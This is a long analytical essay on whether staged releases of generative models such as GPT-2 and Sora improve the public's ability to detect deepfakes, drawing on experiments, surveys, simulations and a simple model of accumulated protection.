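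News coverage of a new generator could also work as a booster, depending on what it contains. An alarming story about how convincing the fakes have become resembles the threat booster, which added almost nothing. A story that explains how a particular fake works is closer to the memory booster. Simple reminders helped in one of the phishing trials, but they are less useful to people who don't know what to look for.

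None of these studies tested everyday fakes as boosters. To do so, researchers could teach a random half of their participants about deepfakes and then, for a month, add fakes to the feeds of a random half of each group. At the end, everyone would judge new fakes and new genuine clips. The booster effect would be

(taught, with fakes − taught, without fakes) − (untaught, with fakes − untaught, without fakes)

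where each term is a group's average discernment. The second bracket removes anything that the fakes teach people on their own. Nobody should take a test before the end, since that could act as a booster too. Adding a group whose fakes carried labels would show whether people need to be told what they have seen.

Such an experiment would have to be large. The memory booster raised the effect of the video from 0.23 to 0.44. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, it would need about 700 people in each of the four groups at the end of the month. If 60% dropped out, as in the fifth Maertens experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 7,000 people.

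## What did staged releases of generative models do for the public?

OpenAI released GPT-2 and Sora over many months, so these releases could in principle provide stronger evidence than laboratory studies about whether exposure makes people better at handling fakes. Researchers could treat a release as a natural experiment if it happened to affect some people and not others, because the unaffected group would show what would have happened without it. They would also need a measure of people's skill from before the release.

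### GPT-2 over nine months

The table shows when OpenAI released each version of GPT-2 in 2019. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. The credibility scores come from surveys by Kreps and McCain, which Solaiman and colleagues published with their report.

| Version | Release | Average credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February | not tested |
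| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

For each version of GPT-2, 200 people each read one story it had written. All the stories came from the same prompt, the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. This time, nobody selected the best stories. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear their story was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into one score.

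Text from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was clearly more credible than text from the 355-million version, but the small additional gain from the largest version could be due to chance. OpenAI gave that small gain as one reason it felt comfortable releasing the largest version.

These scores compare versions of GPT-2 and don't show whether the public was adapting. Measuring adaptation would have required testing the same version on similar people in February and again in November. The surveys also included no genuine articles, so they couldn't measure how well people told genuine articles from generated ones.

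One result about the public comes from a survey that Kreps and McCain wrote up in October 2019, eight months after GPT-2's announcement drew wide media attention. Readers could explain their ratings in their own words. Some suspected fake news, and one noticed that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting "2 long and bitter nuclear wars", but none indicated that they thought it had no human author. The survey didn't ask directly whether a machine had written the story, so some readers may have wondered. Still, the possibility apparently didn't occur even to people who noticed that the story made no sense.

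Probably few people had seen GPT-2 at work, because OpenAI published it as code, which is of little use to people who don't program. In May 2019, a developer named Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try the model, so some of the public's exposure came from someone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI listed five findings at the end of GPT-2's nine-month staged release, none of them about whether the public had adapted. People found the model's text convincing, extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda, and detection was difficult. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it thought the field needed standards for studying bias.

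The lack of misuse of GPT-2 doesn't show that its staged release made the public more resilient to deception. OpenAI's staff watched online forums and found that talk of misusing the model followed the publicity around its announcement, then declined by mid-May 2019. The people involved seemed to lack the skills to carry out their plans. If nobody seriously tried to deceive the public with GPT-2, its release didn't test whether people could resist such deception.

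OpenAI also had limited control over the pace. According to its six-month update, by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers then released larger language models before November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

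Other staged releases have been much shorter. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers and planned to publish the model later, but somebody leaked it after 12 days (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). Research on a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so 12 days is too short to learn much.

### Sora, from preview to shutdown

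Sora's release took longer, and it ended with OpenAI withdrawing the product.

| Date | Step | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Preview | Safety testers and selected artists, designers and filmmakers |
| December 9, 2024 | First public version | Adult ChatGPT subscribers, except in most of Europe |
| September 30, 2025 | Sora 2 and its app | People with an invitation, at first |
| April 26, 2026 | Website and app close | Developers only, through an interface for their own software |
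| September 24, 2026 | Date set for closing the developers' interface | Nobody |

The Decoder reported who could use the Sora preview. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the first public version made clips of up to 20 seconds, often with unrealistic physics. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced better physics and the addition of speech and sound effects. OpenAI told developers on March 24 that their interface would close six months later. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates, and its *Deprecations* page lists no replacement for the interface.

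The December 2024 launch could have made a useful natural experiment, because OpenAI left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Researchers could have tested British and American adults on the same mix of real and fake clips just before the launch and again some months later. The effect of the release would then be

(US after − US before) − (UK after − UK before)

where each term is average discernment. The second bracket removes whatever changed in both countries, such as exposure to other companies' generators. Nobody seems to have done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of d = 0.1, the researchers would have needed about 3,100 people in each of the four groups. Sora clips also reached British social media feeds, so the comparison would have measured the effect of having access to the model more than the effect of seeing its output.

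The Sora 2 app reached a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), but its popularity soon faded. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work. The decision to discontinue Sora seems to have been sudden. TechInformed notes that OpenAI added a video editor to Sora on March 19, five days before the announcement.

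The app had been open for less than seven months. Peebles had presented Sora 2 as an early stage, with much stronger versions to follow, but OpenAI withdrew it before releasing any of them. People could still use rival generators. VentureBeat names Runway, Luma, Kling and Minimax as companies that already had impressive video models, and *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) was recommending alternatives to British readers in October 2026. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that Google and xAI kept developing their video generators and that OpenAI now plans to bring Sora back.

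Even if Sora had taught people something, the next fakes they met would have come from other companies' generators, released on schedules OpenAI didn't set. A developer that stages its own releases still can't make the whole market improve in small steps.

### Labels and the people in the videos

OpenAI called Sora's watermark and provenance data imperfect safeguards, and both soon proved easy to lose. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that several websites already offered to remove the Sora 2 watermark. The same month, the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its provenance data intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to see it.

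OpenAI knew before it launched Sora 2 that people might use others' likenesses without consent. The *Sora 2 System Card* names this risk, and the company restricted uploads of realistic images of people. Users still made deepfakes of living and dead celebrities. In October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after some users had made disrespectful ones. That month, Zelda Williams, daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

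After the criticism, OpenAI required celebrities' consent. MacRumors says these limits reduced interest in the app. If so, the celebrity videos made without consent, which hurt people, were also part of what made Sora 2 such an effective public demonstration.

Better public discernment would not have prevented much of this harm. Zelda Williams knew the videos were fake, and the people who sent them presumably did too. Sexual deepfakes can humiliate someone in the same way even when every viewer knows they are fake. In the adaptation argument, the public is an audience that might be fooled, but the people shown in the videos are harmed separately, and more discerning viewers would not undo that harm.

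### Has the public improved since 2023?

If early releases prepare the public, people should have become better at handling fakes as generators spread. No repeated survey of a representative sample seems to have measured this for deepfakes. The closest evidence comes from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which regularly shows adults a mock scam email and asks what they would do.

According to Greenberg, who reported the latest results, 88% chose a safe response in 2022. The share fell to 86% in 2023, to 83% in the next results, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, and to 82% by 2026. Chatbots and image generators became everyday products over these years.

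Although scam emails differ from deepfakes and the decline may have nothing to do with AI, the trend is hard to reconcile with a public that is becoming generally warier. This test requires only caution, so people who had learned to distrust everything should pass it more often.

Ofcom's results by age also show that time online doesn't reliably make people better at spotting deception. In the results DIGIT reported, 92% of people over 65 responded appropriately to the scam email, compared with 70% of those aged 25 to 34. In 2026, people aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to misjudge a fake social media profile, although Ofcom describes them as highly active online. But the youngest adults did best on that test, so neither age nor exposure fully explains the results.

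Deepfakes are widely known, at least in the UK. SWGfL, an online safety charity, reports an Ofcom survey in which 43% of people aged 16 and over, and half of children aged 8 to 15, said they had seen a deepfake in the past six months. Only 9% of adults felt confident that they could identify one. The 43% figure leaves out anyone who saw a deepfake and believed it, so the true share is higher. The deepfakes children saw were mostly funny or satirical (58%), but 32% had seen one in a scam advertisement.

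Worry about fake news seems to be rising too. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 48 countries and territories, 62% of people said they were worried about it, according to Africa Eco News' *Global trust in news falls to lowest level since 2015*. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that 58% were worried about telling truth from lies online a year earlier. The two summaries are worded differently, so part of the change may come from the question. Trust in news fell in 29 of the 48 markets. Readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* responded to worry about fakes by visiting their newspaper more often, but people in general seem to be losing interest in news, since the share who call themselves highly interested has dropped by 13 points since 2021.

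Most studies of detection measure it only once, and their results differ too much to form a trend. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on photographs and deliberately difficult Midjourney images. They were right 54% of the time and improved little when they tried again. In a study that began in August 2025, Kim and Kim's participants averaged 85%. The difference probably comes mainly from how the researchers chose their images. Depending on their order, two such results could make the public appear to be quickly getting better or worse at detection.

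Kim and Kim found that people who reported more exposure to AI were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 among phone users and 0.13 among computer users. *Human vs. AI* (2024) also found that people with more experience of viewing and creating AI images tended to be more accurate, and presented this as a sign that the skill can be trained.

Exposure explained little of why older people did worse, though. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about six points for every ten years of age. Kim and Kim estimated that exposure statistically accounted for only about 5% of this decline, so more exposure among older people would probably not close much of the gap. Confidence accounted for about 17%, but participants answered the survey after the test, so those who found the test easy might have reported more confidence as a result.

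The only direct before-and-after comparison is still Müller and Choong's voice game, in which discernment fell and suspicion rose between 2021 and 2026. Neither that comparison nor Ofcom's tests can isolate the effect of exposure, because almost everyone in these countries was exposed. They do rule out a large, visible improvement in the skills they measured.

### What the delay gave to institutions

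Staged releases also give time to researchers, companies and lawmakers. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI staged GPT-2's release partly to test for bias and prepare for misuse.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI capabilities at a given level of spread, rather than restricting the capabilities themselves. Its three categories can be used to sort these measures. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defense stops a harmful use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterward. For a scam call that uses a cloned voice to ask for money, a criminal penalty is avoidance, a bank's call back to the customer is defense, and a refund is a remedy. A listener's ability to recognize the fake is one defense among many.

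A staged release gives institutions time to build detection software, but the software can still fall far short of what they need. During GPT-2's release, OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 40 out of 1,000 texts were synthetic. It would catch 38 of them but also flag 48 genuine texts, so most of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of text, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, it would catch practically all 40 and wrongly flag about one.

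Institutions can sometimes use a much weaker detector. Researchers at Middlebury's center on terrorism and extremism tested an existing detector on propaganda generated by versions of GPT-2 they had adapted. It missed most of the fakes but almost never flagged human writing. They pointed out that if it flags even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, experts have good reason to suspect a language model. At that rate, an analyst with 300 posts from the account would get three to six flags. Someone who reads one post in a feed can't use this method.

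It is harder to credit staged releases with changes in banking and law. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit warned banks that criminals were using deepfake identity documents to get past their checks, and listed signs to look for. In May 2025, the United States made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Both measures responded to existing abuse, much of it involving tools that were not released in stages. The fact that institutions adapt after harm is a weak argument for causing some harm early.

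In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that once a leading developer has reached a new capability, falling costs will soon make it widely available. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and says society should use it to prepare, since trying to keep the capability from spreading is unlikely to work for long.

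This is close to OpenAI's view that society needs time, but doesn't require an early public release. The buffer period starts when the capability exists, whether or not the public can use it. For GPT-2, it lasted a few months at most, given how quickly others replicated the model. Banks and platforms could use this period to prepare if the developer told them what was coming. A wide release may shorten it by giving everyone the capability at once.

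### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic began a staged release with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. It withheld the model from the public but gave it to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. About two months later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, so the size of the defenders' benefit is also uncertain.

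When a company patches its software, it protects all its users, including those who have never heard of Mythos, and the flaw stays fixed. There is no comparable fix for the public's ability to spot synthetic media. But banks that verify customers by voice, platforms that label videos and newsrooms that check footage could use early access to a generator to learn which of their procedures it defeats.

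OpenAI gave four research organizations early access to GPT-2 in 2019. They produced much of the most useful evidence from that release, including the credibility surveys and the work on extremist propaganda. The safety testers who tried Sora before launch had a similar role, but they mainly helped OpenAI improve its own safeguards.

One weakness of staged release is that the developer chooses which defenders get early access. Testers who publish unflattering results may fear losing access to the next model, and a small bank is less likely to be chosen than a large one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" make the choice instead.

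### Critics and the developers' reply

From the beginning, critics wanted OpenAI to wait longer before releasing Sora. In February 2024, a commentary in Gulf News urged the company to disclose more about Sora's training data, keep the tool more secret, and consider holding it back because of that year's US election. OpenAI released it about five weeks after the vote. The company said then that it was giving society time to explore the technology, but AIwire (2024) reported that some experts still doubted it was safe.

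A more recent worry is that doubt is spreading faster than skill at spotting fakes. "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything," a cybersecurity expert said in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*. More suspicion makes sense if fakes are common. Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. His estimate doesn't cover everything a person sees online.

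OpenAI tightened Sora 2's rules on celebrities only after it saw what users did, which gives some support to developers who can argue that a release reveals problems no private test would find. But OpenAI had named misuse of likeness as a risk before launch, so it could have required consent from the first day.

Sora's closure also supports the developers' argument that somebody else would release a similar model anyway, because people still had plenty of other video generators after OpenAI withdrew one of the best known. For the same reason, it weakens any claim that the public needed Sora to learn what such generators can do.

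OpenAI could easily have tested part of its argument when it released the Sora 2 app by invitation. It could have chosen the first users by lottery and, a month later, shown new clips from another generator to those users and to people still waiting. Comparing the two groups would have shown whether using the app made people better at recognizing fakes.

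## Could protection build up from one model generation to the next?

People may learn very little from a single release, but small gains could add up over several model generations. This can happen only if enough of each gain lasts until the next generator arrives and still helps people detect that generator's fakes. No published experiment seems to have followed people through such a series. A simple model can show how large the gains would have to be, but it is only an illustration, and the inputs in the first examples are invented.

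### How gains add up

Let g be the public's average gain per release, in percentage points of fakes caught, assuming people don't also reject more genuine material. If half the public gains 10 points and the other half gains nothing, g is 5. Let r be the share of the gain that people retain until the next release, and t the share that transfers to the next generator.

When the second generator arrives, the protection left from the first release is g × rt. The second release adds another g, and the total shrinks by the same factor before the third. If Pₙ is the protection people have left when the generator after release n arrives, then

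Pₙ₊₁ = rt × (g + Pₙ)

Eventually each release adds only as much as people lose before the next one, and protection settles at

P = g × rt ÷ (1 − rt)

If people retain 60% of a gain and 30% of that transfers to the next model, protection is 0.9 points after one release and levels off at about 1.1 points. People would then catch about one more fake in a hundred than they would have without the earlier releases, no matter how many models the developer releases.

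If r and t are both 0.9, protection is 4 points after one release, 12 after four, and settles near 21. People who already catch 75% of fakes without help have only 25 points left to gain. If the amount they learn also shrinks in proportion to the gain still available, protection settles between 11 and 12 points instead of 21.

The table shows where protection settles, in points, when g is 5 and there is no ceiling.

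| Share retained (r) | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 21.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 45.0 |

Only the product rt matters, so good retention can't make up for poor transfer. Someone who remembers everything but can apply only 30% of it to the next generator ends up with 2.1 points. Old lessons are together worth more than one new lesson only if rt exceeds 0.5. If r and t are equal, each has to be above about 0.7.

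### Which values are realistic?

The experiments are consistent with a wide range of values for all three inputs. If a release teaches people no more than practice with feedback did in the main study by Geissler and colleagues, g is zero and no protection accumulates, whatever r and t are. If a release taught as much as their illustrated tips did (13 points), but reached only 12% of the public, g would be about 1.6. The 12% is the share of Instagram users who watched at least half of the ad about manipulation.

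In the main study, people kept about 38% of their gain from the illustrated tips after two weeks, while the face lessons showed no significant loss after five months. Some gaps between model releases are longer than five months. If people kept 78% of a gain each month, as they did after a video in the study by Maertens and colleagues, they would have 8% left after ten months. Forgetting usually slows down, so the real figure would probably be higher.

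Transfer is the least certain, because nobody has measured it directly. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, some people got a general lesson and others got a lesson about a specific generator. Dividing the first group's gain by the second's for each generator gives a rough proxy for transfer. On single faces, this ratio is about 1.1 for StyleGAN2, 0.5 for StyleGAN3, 0.3 for GRAM-HD and 0.05 for GPT-5, and it is negative for SD3.5. These figures could overstate transfer from older models, since the general lesson also covered the newest ones.

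With a gain (g) of 5 points, retention (r) of 0.38 and transfer (t) of 0.05, protection settles at 0.1 points. If g stays the same but people forget nothing and half the gain transfers, protection settles at 5 points. Under this formula, useful protection could therefore build up, but only if people learn something from each release, and exposure alone may not teach them anything.

### What the formula leaves out

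Faster releases should help in one respect, because people have less time to forget and each generator differs less from the last. If a developer halves the interval while the technology improves at the same pace, each share rises to its square root, so r goes from 0.6 to 0.77 and t from 0.3 to 0.55. If people still gain 5 points from each release, protection settles at 3.7 points instead of 1.1. But people may have less time to learn from each release, and journalists may lose interest in a new model every few weeks. If the gain per release falls below about 1.5 points, protection settles lower than it would on the slower schedule.

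Protection also settles at a fixed level, while fakes may keep getting harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a study by Högemann and colleagues in which people detected far fewer images of landscapes, buildings and interiors when the images came from more advanced models. If the share of fakes that people catch without help drops by 3 points with each generation, 1.1 points of protection wouldn't offset even the first drop, while the more optimistic 21 points would offset seven. The decline isn't inevitable, since faces from some newer generators have been easier to spot.

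General suspicion could build up faster than discernment because it transfers more easily: someone who distrusts every video doesn't need to know a new generator's flaws. Suppose each release also leads people to reject 2 more genuine items in every 100. With the same r of 0.6 but a t of 0.9, these extra mistakes settle at 2.3 per 100 genuine items, while the gain on fakes stays at 1.1 per 100 fakes. People would then make more mistakes overall unless fakes made up more than about two thirds of what they saw. These inputs are also invented, but they could produce the pattern in the voice game, where suspicion rose and sensitivity fell.

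An average also doesn't show who is protected. Heavy users of AI probably learn more from each release and stay in practice. If so, a series of releases would widen the gap between them and lighter users. For example, someone who gains 10 points from each release and has an rt of 0.81 soon reaches the ceiling, while someone who gains 2 points and has an rt of 0.18 never gets beyond half a point.

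Older people, who did worse in the study by Kim and Kim, are more likely to be in the second group. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, too, people aged 18 to 24 did best before training. If half the public gains 10 points and the other half gains nothing, the average gain per person is 5 points. But if four out of five scam calls go to the half that gains nothing, the average gain per call is only 2 points. Teaching could reach the second group more directly. Guo and colleagues found no consistent difference in how much each age group gained from their lessons, although the age groups were too small to rule out a difference.

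### Does protecting some people shield others?

Vaccinating enough people can protect those who aren't vaccinated, because the disease no longer spreads. Something similar might happen with fakes if people who recognize them stop passing them on. This could help with viral clips, but not with a private phone call that uses a cloned voice.

*Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on 1,000 simulated citizens. Each held a belief between 0 and 1, with the truth at 0.5. Over 25 rounds, they received messages from broadcasters and each other, and rejected any that seemed untrustworthy or manipulative. They also updated their beliefs and cut ties with people they no longer found credible. Training made them more sensitive to signs of manipulation. The effect began to fade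 after two rounds, but trained citizens sometimes passed the training on to their contacts.

The researchers trained either 60% of the citizens at the start or 20% on each of three occasions. Both schedules eventually raised sensitivity by a similar amount. Training all 60% at the start worked better against a biased broadcaster, because citizens rejected more misleading messages before their beliefs became fixed. A staged release looks more like the slower schedule, since people would learn a little at each stage.

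Pilditch and colleagues call the 60% "probably optimistic", but their assumption about the strength of training is even more optimistic. They took an effect of d = 0.3 from earlier experiments and raised each trained citizen's sensitivity by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Cohen's d is measured in standard deviations, and the citizens' starting sensitivities had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a d of 0.3 would be a rise of 0.015. The rise would still be only about 0.08 if d were based on the random variation the model adds to each judgment, which has a standard deviation of 0.25.

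By a rough calculation from the published formula, a citizen of medium sensitivity rejects a typical biased message as manipulative about 2% of the time before training and 14% just after it. With a rise of 0.08, the rate just after training would be about 3% instead of 14%.

In the simulation, citizens rarely rejected truthful messages, but this too depends on the assumption that the average citizen started close to the truth. Broadcasters used more manipulation the further their message was from what the average citizen already believed. If most people had been wrong, the honest broadcaster's messages would have carried the warning signs of manipulation, which a good deepfake might lack.

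Rai, Sharma and Meena (2025), in *IPSR Model*, adapted equations for the spread of disease, which make it possible to calculate how many people would need protection. Let R be the number of new spreaders that each spreader creates when nobody is protected, and e the proportion by which a lesson lowers the chance that someone exposed to the misinformation becomes a spreader. Misinformation dies out if the protected share of the population is greater than

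(1 − 1/R) ÷ e

In Rai and colleagues' main example, R is 2.5 and the lesson lowers the chance by 90%, so two thirds of people would need protection. They protected 37%, which made the outbreak smaller but didn't prevent it. In another simulation, the lesson lowered the chance by only half. The formula then gives 120%, so the misinformation would spread even if everyone had taken the lesson.

A realistic effect may be smaller than that. *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling of misinformation* (2024) assumed a reduction of about 20%, based on trials of training campaigns. It targeted the training at the community that had caused the most infections. As more of that community took part, fewer people across the network were infected. Training the people who cause the most infections can therefore help others even without stopping an outbreak. By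 the formula above, a 20% reduction could stop an outbreak only if R was below 1.25.

*Who should fight the spread of fake news?* (2024) comes closest to simulating early release. In a simulated network of 100 people, well-connected members spread mild misinformation for 20 time steps before stronger forms arrive. But the modelers have to decide what a simulated person learns from a mild falsehood, so such a model can't show that weak fakes protect real people.

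All these simulations depend on lessons changing what people share, and the evidence for that is weak. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* found no reliable effect on sharing misinformation, though people became slightly more willing to share real information (d = 0.09). Three of the five lessons that Geissler and colleagues tested made people less willing to share deepfakes, but the effect was gone after two weeks. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who learn about emotional manipulation engage less with it while scrolling, and found a limited effect.

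The largest field test was inconclusive. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) aimed ads at 967,640 Twitter users who followed accounts that had posted apparent misinformation. Some users were meant to see an inoculation video and others a video about children's learning. The researchers found no meaningful change in what users posted or shared, but Twitter's targeting was so imprecise that only about 7.5% of the intended users could have seen their video. Even if the inoculation video had cut misinformation sharing by 10% among its viewers, the average across the whole group would have fallen by less than 1%.

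Classroom lessons in the Indian state of Bihar provide better evidence that protection can spread. *Countering misinformation* reports a field experiment in 583 villages with more than 13,500 students aged 13 to 18. Four months after the lessons, the students were still better at judging information, and their parents had improved too. The parents probably improved because their children talked to them about the lessons, which is different from the herd immunity in the simulations. The lessons covered misinformation in general, so they may not work as well for deepfakes.

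### Teaching without a release

Even if protection built up, a developer might be able to produce it by showing people examples without releasing the model. The illustrated tips from Geissler and colleagues used only five fake images, four made with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. People then did better on test images that included Midjourney output, so the tips worked on more than one generator of the same period.

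A lesson with examples from the new generator also avoids most of the transfer problem. The GPT-5 lesson added 12 points in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. If it worked as well outside the experiment, teaching it to about one person in eleven would produce the same 1.1-point average gain that accumulated in the first example. This comparison slightly overstates the lesson's benefit, because participants saw only fakes from the generator they had studied, while people online rarely know which generator they might be dealing with.

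Reaching people with ads is fairly cheap. Van der Linden and colleagues paid $8.25 per thousand appearances of their Instagram ad, so a billion appearances would cost $8.25 million, though many people would scroll past. In *A psychological vaccine against misinformation*, van der Linden writes that Google's campaigns have reached most social media users in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, but he thinks herd immunity would probably also require lessons in schools. Schools reach nearly all children, including those who would skip an ad, but not the older adults who may need the help most.

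Unlike a curated lesson, a public release gives users daily practice with the model and reveals unexpected forms of misuse that people can learn from. A popular app can also attract more attention than an educational ad, although journalists could also draw attention by reporting on examples from a small group of testers.

Any extra learning from the early model has to be weighed against the model's harm. Suppose the model causes E successful deceptions. If people later face A attempts to deceive them with stronger fakes, a gain of P percentage points in protection prevents A × P/100 of them. With a gain of 0.9 points, the release prevents as many deceptions as it causes only if A is at least 111 times E. With 21 points, A needs to be about five times E. If a curated lesson could have provided some of that protection, the developer should count only what the release adds. For example, if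 the lesson alone would have provided 0.6 of the 0.9 points, the release adds 0.3 points and A has to be at least 333 times E.
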